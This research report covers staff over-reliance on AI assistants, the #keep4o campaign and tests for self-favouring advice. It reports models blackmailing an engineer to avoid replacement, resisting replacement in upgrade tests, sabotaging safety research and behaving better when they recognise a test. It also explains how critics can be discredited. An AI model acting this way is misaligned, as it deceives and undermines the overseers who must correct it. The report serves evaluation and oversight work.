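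In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential also got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings fell below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by saying they regretted it. But people who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. A satisfaction survey would therefore be a poor way to tell whether an assistant had weakened its users' judgement.

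These ratings fit Oberman's assumption that people who defer more also approve more, but they don't establish it, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also found only limited support for the idea that training on approval makes disempowering replies more common. They used a standard model of human preferences to pick the best of up to 32 draft replies to prompts that invited disempowering replies, and this did not change the share of such replies much. The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential did rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why, but different users may have started giving ratings.

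The study covers consumers and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether any one person's reliance grew, and it reveals little about officials. Its definitions are still useful. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as harmful in itself, since a patient may be right to follow a doctor. Similarly, high reliance within an organisation is a problem mainly if people also follow the advice when it is wrong.

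### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Reliance can also lead users to defend a system. OpenAI's GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when the company replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed most users' access to the older model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o again, and it did so on 13 February. By then, it said, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

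*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% described dependence on the model for work. One user called it a partner in a creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. About 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion, sometimes one with a name, and 6% expressed both. Most posts fitted none of Lai's categories.

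Lai also examined why private disappointment became a public demand. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of the others. The share was 52% among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of those. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not clearly more likely to express grief. The link with rights claims is a correlation in a small sample, but it suggests that an organisation withdrawing a system might face less resistance if it gave notice and let people keep the old one for a while.

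The protesters were a small and very active group. All of Lai's posts came from 381 accounts. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. These came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each. Activity peaked around the final retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement, and 11% personalised help or a shared history of work. Only 2% of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

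The campaign continued after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that supporters were still active in October. One of them had proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. That would let anyone with suitable hardware run GPT-4o, and OpenAI could never withdraw it again. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported similar complaints in November about a later model.

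These protests show that users will defend a system's continued use and that a developer may give in, but not that GPT-4o planned any of this. Neither Lai nor Wu investigated whether the model had encouraged the campaign, and the users' own reasons are enough to explain it. Ordinary training effects can also explain the model's agreeable manner. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the answers too flattering, and it later described GPT-5 as reducing unhealthy emotional reliance.

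OpenAI did eventually retire GPT-4o, which is evidence against the strongest fears about dependence. But users' protests helped keep the model in ChatGPT for about six months after its first removal, and OpenAI says feedback from users attached to it also shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4o had replacements that most users accepted. Withdrawal would be harder for a government department that had built its procedures around one system and had no replacement.

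An overseer facing such a campaign should find out how many people are behind it and what they would lose. A few hundred accounts can produce many posts, but staff who depend heavily on an assistant may say nothing until someone proposes to remove it.

### Measures an organisation can track

Mitchell and colleagues propose most of the measures in this table. An organisation could adapt them for staff who approve an assistant's work or act on its advice.

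| Measure | How to take it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Advice overruled | Compare recommendations with final decisions each month | The rate also falls when the advice improves |
| Errors caught | Plant known errors in the assistant's output and count how many staff find | Staff may learn what planted errors look like |
| Review time | Compare minutes spent with the length and difficulty of each item | People get faster with practice |
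| Requests for evidence | Count how often reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise | People may ask for show if they know someone is counting |
| Changes of mind | Have staff record their own view before they see the advice | Good advice should change some minds |
| Unaided performance | Give staff comparable cases with the assistant switched off | It needs a baseline from before launch |

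The rate at which staff overrule the assistant is the easiest measure to collect and the easiest to misread, because it can fall either when the assistant improves or when staff become less careful. Suppose that in January an assistant makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and staff overrule 12, including 8 of the wrong ones. In June they overrule only 6 out of 100, including 4 wrong ones. If the assistant made just 5 mistakes in June, staff caught 80% of them, the same as in January. If it still made 10, they caught only 40%.

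An organisation can measure how often people catch the assistant's errors by planting some itself, because it then knows how many there are. Airport security uses the same method when it inserts images of dangerous items into baggage scans. The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real mistakes, and someone has to remove each one before anyone acts on it. An organisation would need about 80 planted errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. That is feasible for a department over several months, but not for judging one official.

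Testing people without the assistant shows whether they can still do the work themselves, which records of their assisted work cannot show. Suppose a team judges 80% of test cases correctly before it starts using the assistant. A year later, it scores 90% with the assistant and 60% without it. A productivity report would show a 10-point improvement, even though the team's own ability had fallen by 20 points. Some organisations might accept that trade-off, but it is worse for staff whose job is to notice when the assistant is wrong.

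The most direct way to estimate reliance is to have officials record their own view before they see the assistant's advice. If an official's first view differs from the recommendation in 50 cases and the official then adopts the recommendation in 35 of them, the official switched in 70% of disagreements. The organisation should then check in how many of those 35 cases the official did some independent checking before switching. It should also calculate the percentage separately for decisions about the assistant's own access, budget and supervision, because officials' trust in its other work could carry over to them. There will be few of these decisions, so reading each one may be more useful than calculating a percentage.

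Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use it against staff. People also change their behaviour once a measure becomes a target. For example, if the organisation rewards reviewers for overruling the system, they may reject sound advice to look independent. Reporting results by team rather than by person would reduce both problems, as would responding to missed errors with rest, rotation or retraining instead of a penalty.

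An organisation can also schedule a day without the assistant and record which tasks stop, which take longer, and who asks for an exemption. It learns most by doing this early, while it still has staff who remember how to work without it and can take over the tasks that stop.

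## Testing whether the system's advice favours its own wider use

Relying heavily on an assistant does the most harm when its errors all favour the same outcome. Errors split evenly between buying more AI and buying less partly cancel out over many decisions, but if nearly all of them favour more, the organisation keeps expanding its use of AI without good reason. To detect this bias, an assessor can ask many pairs of questions that differ in only one detail and compare the answers.

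### Training text, pleasing people, or a goal

A language model first learns to predict a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Much recent writing links AI with growth and progress, and a model may recommend AI because it has learned that association. If so, the bias should favour AI in general, including rivals' products, and should be present before the developer has rewarded the model for any answer.

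Later in training, developers reward answers that people rate highly, or that another model predicts they would. An official who has just proposed an AI project will probably rate encouragement above criticism, so this training can teach a model to encourage such projects. When Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, the models learned to deceive and manipulate those users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else, so an assessor posing as an ordinary user would have seen nothing wrong. If a model favours AI projects because it has learned to please people, that bias should shrink or reverse when the user sounds sceptical about AI.

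A system might also favour its own wider use because that would serve a goal it is pursuing, as the claim supposes. The bias should then appear wherever an answer could affect the system's use, even if the question doesn't mention the system, and weaken when nobody will act on the answer.

In practice these causes are hard to separate. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) compared 102 models across 42 brand categories. Models name Nike when asked for an example of a running shoe, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In three models whose training is open to inspection, pretraining had already linked the recommended brands with advice. Further training, based on judgements of which of two answers was better, then shifted the recommendations by 11 to 24 points, although the training examples contained almost no brands. Parikh suspects that this shift reflects the preferences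 of the models used to judge the answers. A preference for a developer's own products might arise in a similar way, without anyone having rewarded it.

A developer can look for the stage of training at which a tilt appears by asking saved versions of the model the same questions. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) used this method to study geopolitical bias in seven model families. All three Western developers' models became less favourable to China after pretraining, and three of the four Chinese developers' models became more favourable. In Qwen, the standard deviation in favourability across countries grew from 3.9 to 30.3 points. Comparing versions can rule out pretraining as the main source of a tilt, but it can't show whether the tilt comes from eagerness to please or from a goal, because later training could produce either.

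Some preferences have no obvious source in a model's training. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gave twenty models choices between tasks and found, for example, a strong tendency to avoid real-estate work. An assessor who can't explain a bias in a system's advice therefore shouldn't conclude that the system has a hidden aim.

### How strongly models favour AI as a subject

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The 100 prompts were requests for five ranked recommendations on investments, fields of study, careers or start-ups, and none mentioned AI. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. Nearly every list of study fields or start-ups included it, compared with 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists.

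Nobody knows how often a fair list would include AI, so these figures show prominence rather than bias. The prompts also asked for the best or most promising current options, and other research has found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

Salary estimates are a better test because they can be checked against actual pay. The researchers took 2,004 American job records, half of them for AI jobs, and matched the two halves by year, occupation, state, industry and pay level. On average, the models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% and the others by 3.5%. For 495 pairs of jobs, the researchers then swapped the titles and kept every other detail the same. Giving a job the AI title raised the estimate by about 10%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more.

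The swap changed the whole title, so something other than the reference to AI may explain part of the effect. A general enthusiasm for high technology might explain some of it, but a third experiment makes that less likely. The models estimated how many degrees and certificates university programmes had awarded, and they overestimated the number for AI programmes by 28% relative to similar computing programmes. All 11 models leaned towards AI in both the salary and the degree experiments, but they probably learned from much of the same text, so these aren't 11 independent confirmations. The researchers turned off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so an assistant that reasons before it answers might show a smaller bias.

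An assistant with this bias might recommend its own expansion over hiring two more staff, but it might recommend a rival's AI system just as readily, so the bias is weak evidence that the assistant favours itself. The bias could still matter a great deal to an organisation choosing between AI and people.

### Stated trust and actual choices

Asking an assistant directly whether it trusts AI more than people would be easier, but the answer may be misleading. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100.

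The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions each from the human and the algorithm, along with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better predictor in half the trials, so a model that followed the evidence would have bet on it half the time. Instead, the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. On heart disease, where the preference was weakest, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the human 35%, and otherwise expressed no preference. Five of the eight models were significantly better at spotting the stronger predictor when it was the algorithm, on all six tasks.

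These results come from models available in mid-2024, so the gap may be a different size in current ones. The results don't contradict the findings of Trabelsi and colleagues, since a model can express more trust in doctors and still overestimate the salary of an AI engineer. They suggest that an assistant's modest remarks about AI are poor evidence of how it will advise on a particular proposal. An assessor should test what the assistant chooses when given the relevant facts.

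An assistant may favour a document because a language model wrote it. Laurito and colleagues (2025) found that language models tend to favour text written by language models, and Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models grading text favour their own output. Suppose an assistant drafts the proposal to extend its use, an accountant writes the objection, and the assistant summarises both for the committee. Its summary may make the proposal look stronger even if the assistant has no preference about the outcome. An organisation can check for this by having the assistant rewrite the accountant's objection without changing any of its claims, then comparing the assistant's ratings of the two versions. People should also rate both versions, without knowing who wrote them, because the rewritten one might be clearer.

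### The swap test

An assessor can use the method of the salary experiment to test the assistant's advice about itself. The assessor collects proposals for wider use, preferably real ones, and makes two copies of each. One copy names the assistant as the system that would get more users, access or freedom to act, and the other names a rival. Everything else stays the same, including the cost, the pilot results and the known faults. The assistant judges each copy in a separate session, with no memory of the other, and must recommend approval or rejection.

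Suppose the assessor does this with 200 pairs and gets these results:

| | Approves the rival | Rejects the rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Approves itself** | 90 pairs | 40 pairs |
| **Rejects itself** | 20 pairs | 50 pairs |

The assistant approves itself in 130 of the 200 cases (65%) and the rival in 110 (55%), a tilt of 10 percentage points.

To see whether chance could explain this, the assessor can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 60 pairs where the two answers differ. If the name made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to favour the assistant or the rival, like a coin toss. With $b$ pairs in which the assistant approves only itself and $c$ in which it approves only the rival, the test statistic is:

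$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-20)^2}{40+20} \approx 6.7$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 in about one of every 100 such tests. The size of the tilt is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5 to 17.5 points. The p-value also depends on how often the assistant changes its answer. If it had approved only itself in 70 pairs and only the rival in 50, the tilt would still be 10 points, but the p-value would be about 0.07.

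Detecting smaller tilts takes many more pairs. If the two answers still differed in 30% of pairs, an assessor would need about 940 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point tilt, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Running that many questions takes only an afternoon, but few organisations have 940 different proposals. Rewording each proposal several times helps less than it seems to, because the answers to different versions of one proposal tend to agree. Trabelsi and colleagues had the same problem with their recommendation prompts, and grouped all the rewordings of each question when they calculated the uncertainty.

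The assistant may also favour its own name because of what it has read, such as a report that the rival had a security breach last year or more frequent praise for its own name. To separate the effect of the name from that of the assistant's identity, the assessor can repeat the test after telling the assistant that it is the rival. Suppose an assistant called Alder approves Alder 10 percentage points more often than its rival, Birch. If the gap stays the same when the assistant is told that it is Birch, it favours the name. If it instead approves Birch 10 points more often, it favours whichever system it has been told it is. This check works only if the assistant accepts the new identity, which training may have made difficult.

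Other changes to the same proposals help to distinguish the possible causes.

| What the assessor changes | What a difference in approvals suggests |
|---|---|
| The assistant becomes a rival AI system | A lean towards its own use, or towards a familiar name |
| Another product from the same developer becomes a rival's product | A lean towards the developer |
| An AI system becomes extra staff with the same cost and results | A lean towards AI in general |
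| An enthusiastic user becomes a sceptical one | A tendency to agree with the user |
| An open decision becomes one already made and impossible to reverse | Advice that depends on whether it can affect the outcome |

A scheming system could easily answer direct questions about deployment fairly, so the test set should also include indirect ones, such as whether to cut an audit team's budget. In one version the team audits the assistant, and in the other it audits the rival. If the assistant recommends the cut more often when it is the one being audited, it has a bias that direct questions might miss.

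### What a tilt says about motive

The result in the 200-pair example is good evidence that changing the name changes the advice. The p-value doesn't measure why the answers differ, so it doesn't imply a 99% chance that the assistant is pursuing wider use. Training text, user ratings or a line in the vendor's standing instructions could each produce the same counts of 40 and 20. The assessor should therefore also run the test without those instructions.

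If the tilt follows the assistant's identity rather than the name, persists with sceptical users, and disappears once the decision is final, training text and eagerness to please become much weaker explanations. A goal of wider use would fit the pattern better, although the assistant might have learned to be more careful, or more promotional, when someone is about to act on its advice. If the test finds no tilt, the assistant may be even-handed, may have recognised the test, or may slant only the kinds of question that the assessor left out.

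An organisation can bar the assistant from advising on its own access without first knowing why the advice is biased. The cause matters more when the organisation decides whether to trust the system's other work, and when the developer tries to fix the bias. If the bias came from training text, the developer could retrain the model and test it again. But if it came from a goal the model has, training it to pass the swap test might teach it to hide the bias.

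### How models respond to being replaced

The tests that have attracted the most attention threaten a model with replacement. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails saying that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing its values, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting replacement. The result shows that the model could take extreme action to avoid being replaced, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary office. People overseeing deployment decisions are also more likely to receive a slanted recommendation than a threat.

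*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer test. In it, 23 models each judged 1,000 software upgrades twice with identical performance figures, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its proposed replacement. The replacement was always better on average, by up to 5 points. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system, but installing the new one when it was the new one.

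Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The rate was 78% for a version of Grok 4, 61% for GPT-5.2, 20% for GPT-5.1 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. More capable models were not reliably better. Unlike the swap test, this measure doesn't subtract reversals in the opposite direction, so a model that answered at random would score 25%. But the researchers found that these reversals were extremely rare, so random answers can't explain the high scores.

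The models' reasons changed with their roles. A biased model would cite switching costs and operational risks that the scenario hadn't mentioned when it was the system in use, but dismiss the same costs and call a tiny improvement a critical advantage when it was the replacement. This happened most often when the two systems were less than 2 points apart, so that either recommendation was defensible. Real deployment decisions are often that close. An assessor could look for the same pattern by listing the objections an assistant raises to a rival's proposal and checking whether it raises them against its own.

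Some reluctance to switch is reasonable. When models judged the same upgrades from an outsider's position, they also often kept the old system if the improvement was small. But the most biased models departed from the outsider's judgement far more in the role of the system in use than in the role of the proposed replacement, so most of the inconsistency came from resisting replacement. The bias also persisted when the researchers described the system in use as a known security risk. Reasoning before answering reduced the bias, which fell from 77% to 33% between two versions of one Qwen model.

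This test may partly measure how well a model plays a role, because someone who tells a model that it is the system in use and asks whether to "stick with your system" may seem to want an advocate. Instructions changed the results a great deal. Telling the non-reasoning Qwen model to put the company's interests above its own cut the rate from 77% to 48%. Migliarini and colleagues say their measure captures choices rather than underlying motives, and warn that training a model to score well on it would hide the problem without removing its cause.

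Another version of the test used real names and published test scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, even though Claude scored higher than it did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every challenger at least half the time, including some with worse scores. Its very low rate in the main test may reflect a habit of giving way, which would also make it a bad adviser. Calling the replacement a fine-tuned version of the old system also lowered resistance in the Qwen models. An assessor who finds no bias towards the assistant itself should still check for bias towards its developer's next model.

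Later tests of related behaviour don't show steady improvement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests whether they sabotage safety research. AISI explains that a model might do this if it had learned to preserve or extend its own capabilities or those of its successors. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage in four models. AISI later reported that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and was much more likely to produce output that misrepresented its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. None of these tests involved asking a model for advice about its own deployment.

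### When a model recognises the test

All of these tests lose value if the model can tell it is being tested, because a misaligned system could then give fair answers until the test was over.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that an assistant is misaligned. On a certain question, a misaligned assistant would slant its answer 60% of the time, and a well-behaved one would appear to do so 5% of the time. A fair answer should then lower the assessor's estimate to about 4.5%. But if a misaligned assistant recognised the test 90% of the time, and then answered exactly as a well-behaved one would, a fair answer should lower the estimate only to about 9.5%, so the assessor would learn almost nothing from it.

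In a follow-up for Anthropic, Lynch and colleagues (2025) sorted Claude Opus 4's runs in the blackmail scenario by what the model had written about its situation. It blackmailed the engineer in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The model may have hidden its behaviour when it suspected a test, or it may have been more willing to blackmail in the kinds of run that also seemed realistic. In the experiment by Migliarini and colleagues, the reasoning Qwen model's rate was 33% without the words "This is an evaluation" and 20% with them, but the rate without the words had varied by about 15 points between runs, so the drop could be chance.

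Newer models think about being tested much more than older ones did. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model could do this every time without believing it was being tested or acting differently as a result.

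Anthropic has tried to measure how often treating a situation as a test affects a model's choices, by examining the model's internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that it appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic's report gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that, an outsider can't tell how far to discount the good results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

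Experts can disagree about why models' behaviour has improved, even with access to the same events. In an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

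Bad behaviour is still informative when a model thinks it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated that incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same reasoning, if an assistant favours itself in a swap test, evaluators shouldn't discount the result because the assistant wrote that the proposal looked artificial.

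Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Testers with that access can look for internal signs of recognition or try to suppress them and see whether the answers change. Most organisations that buy an assistant won't have this access, but they can still make the swap test look like ordinary work by using their own past proposals with the usual files and instructions, and spreading the questions over several weeks.

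An organisation can also examine advice that the assistant gave before anyone planned a test. The organisation could collect all the assistant's recommendations from the past year about its own access and about other suppliers' software, hide the names, and have independent reviewers judge how strong the case for each proposal was. If the assistant supported weak proposals for itself more often than equally weak ones for others, the difference would be worth investigating. Real proposals differ in many ways besides the name, so this comparison is less exact than a swap test. But the assistant had no reason to behave as if it were being tested, unless it suspected that someone might later review its advice.

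## Why discrediting critics is effective

A swap test that finds a tilt protects people only if decision-makers believe whoever reports it. A *critic* is anyone who argues, publicly or inside an organisation, against deploying a system more widely. Discrediting a critic can defeat a true warning as easily as a false one, because it only requires giving people a reason to stop listening. Refuting the critic would require evidence, which may not exist if the critic is right.

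### Listeners judge the person who gives the warning

Most committee members can't check a claim about a model's internal activity, but they can ask who is making it, how much that person knows and what that person stands to gain. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work arguing that most people must decide whom to trust before they can decide what is true. This is sensible when people don't understand a subject, but it means that anyone who changes their opinion of a critic also changes their estimate of the danger the critic describes.

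Suppose a committee thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. It believes that a certain critic would warn about 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. If the critic warns about this system, the chance of danger becomes:

$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{warning}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 50\%$$

Of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be dangerous, and the critic would warn about 90 of them, along with 90 of the 900 safe ones. Half the warnings would be right. Now suppose someone convinces the committee that the critic is an alarmist who would warn about 60% of safe systems. The committee would then expect 540 false warnings alongside the 90 true ones, so a warning would raise its estimate of the chance of danger only from 10% to 14%, even though nobody has answered the critic's argument.

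Other beliefs about the critic have different effects.

| What the committee believes | Chance of danger after the warning |
|---|---|
| The critic warns about 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones | 50% |
| The critic warns about 60% of safe systems | 14% |
| The critic misses half of all dangerous systems | 36% |
| A second, equally reliable critic has reached the same view independently | 90% |
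| The second critic is only repeating the first | 50% |
| Six independent critics agree, but each would warn about 60% of safe systems | 56% |

Calling critics alarmists does much more damage than saying they overlook problems, because they have already noticed the problem they are warning about. If the committee thinks all the critics are alarmists, six of them have about the same effect as one it trusts. An attacker can also leave each critic's reputation alone and suggest that they all belong to the same circle, so that the committee counts ten warnings as one.

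### Which personal attacks work

To measure the effect of different attacks, Barnes and colleagues showed 439 American students, and later 199 American adults, short scientific claims credited to named researchers. The claims were invented or obscure, so that participants would have no firm opinion about them. Some claims came with a sentence criticising the study, the researcher or both. Participants rated their attitude to the claim itself on a six-point scale. The table shows how much the average rating fell compared with the same claim without criticism.

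| Subject of the extra sentence | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the study, such as the lack of a control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Made-up data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Made-up data in one of the researcher's earlier studies | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The researcher's financial interest in the result | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The researcher's degree from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
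| The researcher's reputation among colleagues for sloppy work | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The last two effects were small enough to be due to chance, and the other four did not reliably differ from each other. Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the data to do the most damage, but mentioning a consulting fee lowered ratings about as much as saying the experiment was flawed. A single sentence about money or misconduct lowered ratings by 12% to 19% of the scale. A whole conversation with an AI moved people's views by roughly the same amount in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, although opinions about an unfamiliar foot powder are probably easier to change than opinions about policy.

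These participants seem to have forgiven incompetence more readily than dishonesty. An attacker who knew this would find it more effective to mention that a critic sells books about the dangers of AI or once worked for a rival company than to call the critic stupid. Such claims may be true and relevant, but they do harm when listeners treat them as a substitute for examining the warning.

Attacks can also hurt the attacker. In *How Politicians' Attacks on Science Communication Influence Public Perceptions of Journalists*, Egelhofer (2023) showed 548 Austrians a fictional politician's Twitter page with news about two scientific studies. In some versions, the politician accused the scientists or the journalists of lying. On average, the accusations had no detectable effect on trust in scientists or belief in the findings, but the politician's trustworthiness rating fell from 3.71 to 3.05 on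 a seven-point scale. People with strongly anti-elitist views instead trusted the attacker more, and there was weaker evidence that they also believed the findings less.

The two experiments differ in ways that may explain the results. The extra sentences in the first accused a named person of something specific, and participants had no attacker to distrust. In the second, a politician with an obvious political motive openly accused a whole profession. Egelhofer also suspects that trust in an individual scientist is easier to damage than trust in scientists generally. If so, the most harmful attack is aimed at one person and appears to come from a neutral source, such as an AI assistant's background briefing that mentions a critic's consulting work in passing.

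Some listeners are already inclined to distrust a critic. *When the Shot Backfires*, a review of how science communication fails, lists disparaging the source among people's common responses to findings that threaten their view of themselves or their group. An official who approved a system has this kind of reason to think badly of someone who later calls it dangerous. Critics can't avoid suspicion by sticking to the facts, either. In an experiment described in *Controversy matters*, people thought a climate scientist was trying to persuade them even when the scientist only reported findings.

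### One dissenter makes it easier for others to disagree

A critic can affect a decision without convincing anyone, because people who already have doubts find it easier to express them when they aren't alone. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the classic experiments on this. A student sat with six to eight others, and each said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People judging alone got this wrong less than 1% of the time. But the others in the group were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. In those rounds, the 123 students tested agreed with the group 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

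Asch then changed who else was in the room.

| The other people in the room | Student's wrong answers |
|---|---|
| One person who gives the wrong answer | 3.6% |
| Two who do | 13.6% |
| Three who do | 31.8% |
| Fifteen who do | 31.2% |
| A majority who do, and one person who answers correctly | About a quarter of the rate without this ally |
| A majority who do, and one person whose answer is even further from the truth | 9% |

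In the last row, even a dissenter who was plainly wrong freed the students to give their own answers. A critic with a poor argument may therefore help a colleague with a better one to speak up, and an organisation that excludes critics whenever they are wrong loses this benefit.

In another version, an ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. The student's errors rose to about the level of students who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally instead left for an appointment. By analogy, a critic who publicly recants may isolate the remaining doubters more than one who resigns.

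The basic result has held up, though the effect varies in size. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with Swiss students and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when each correct answer earned one franc. They also asked political questions. The share of students who said yes was, on average, 38 percentage points higher when everyone else had said yes than when everyone else had said no. They cite an earlier review of 44 close replications, which found an average error rate of 25%. In *Conformity*, Adetula and colleagues report that the effect has shrunk over the decades. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* emphasizes that Asch's participants contradicted a unanimous group about two-thirds of the time.

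Even so, this pressure could decide a close vote. Suppose ten committee members vote aloud in turn, and six yes votes are enough. The first five say yes, but the other five privately disagree. At Asch's rates, the first of them to vote has a 37% chance of going along with the group. If that member says no, each of the remaining four has an ally and only a 9% chance of going along. The proposal passes 57% of the time. If a critic speaks against the proposal before the vote, all five have an ally from the start, and the proposal passes 38% of the time.

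Real officials may behave differently from students judging lines because they know each other. Franzen and Mader leave open whether pressure is stronger among friends or whether friends tolerate more dissent. People in these experiments answered in front of the group, so having officials write down their votes before the discussion would probably remove much of the pressure.

### Attacks deter other critics

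The most direct evidence of deterrence comes from a dispute over American research grants. In 2003, members of Congress and a conservative lobbying group criticised grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), most of them for research on sexual behaviour or drug use. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and no scientist lost funding. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed the scientists about three years later. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said they now removed controversial words from the titles and summaries of their applications, and 24% said they had reframed or dropped studies (the two groups may overlap). Four had made major career changes, including one who left the country and one who left academic research.

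The attack failed to cut any grants, but it changed what scientists were willing to propose. It also strengthened some people's resolve. About 10% were proud to be on the list, and several called it a badge of honour, but even they censored their applications.

Only about half the scientists answered the survey, and Kempner had no comparison group of scientists who hadn't been criticised. All the respondents had been targets, so the survey doesn't show how much an attack on one person deters onlookers. Removing a word from a grant application is also much milder self-censorship than staying silent about a danger.

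Attacks evidently deter some people from speaking publicly. The journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken publicly about Covid-19. The Independent reported that 15% had received death threats, and that those attacked most often were the most likely to say it had greatly affected their willingness to speak to the media. But 85% of all respondents still described their experience with the media as always or mostly positive, according to Times Higher Education. In *Coping with an antagonistic climate*, several researchers told interviewers they had become cautious with journalists after outlets misrepresented their work.

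Discrediting one critic can deter others, which matters more when fewer people know about the problem. Suppose each person who knows of a fault has a 30% chance of reporting it, and an attack on an earlier critic halves this to 15%. If ten people know, the chance that at least one reports it falls from 97% to 80%. If only three know, it falls from 66% to 39%. Deterrence is therefore most dangerous when a developer is using a system internally and only a small team has seen the test results.

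### When a critic's record is a fair reason for doubt

Some critics are wrong repeatedly. If a critic warned about six of the last ten systems that proved safe, the 60% false-alarm rate in the earlier calculation is accurate, and a committee that lowers its estimate to 14% is reasoning well. The people who warn about Agent-5 in *AI 2027* are right, but their warnings follow years of false alarms, so officials are not foolish to doubt them.

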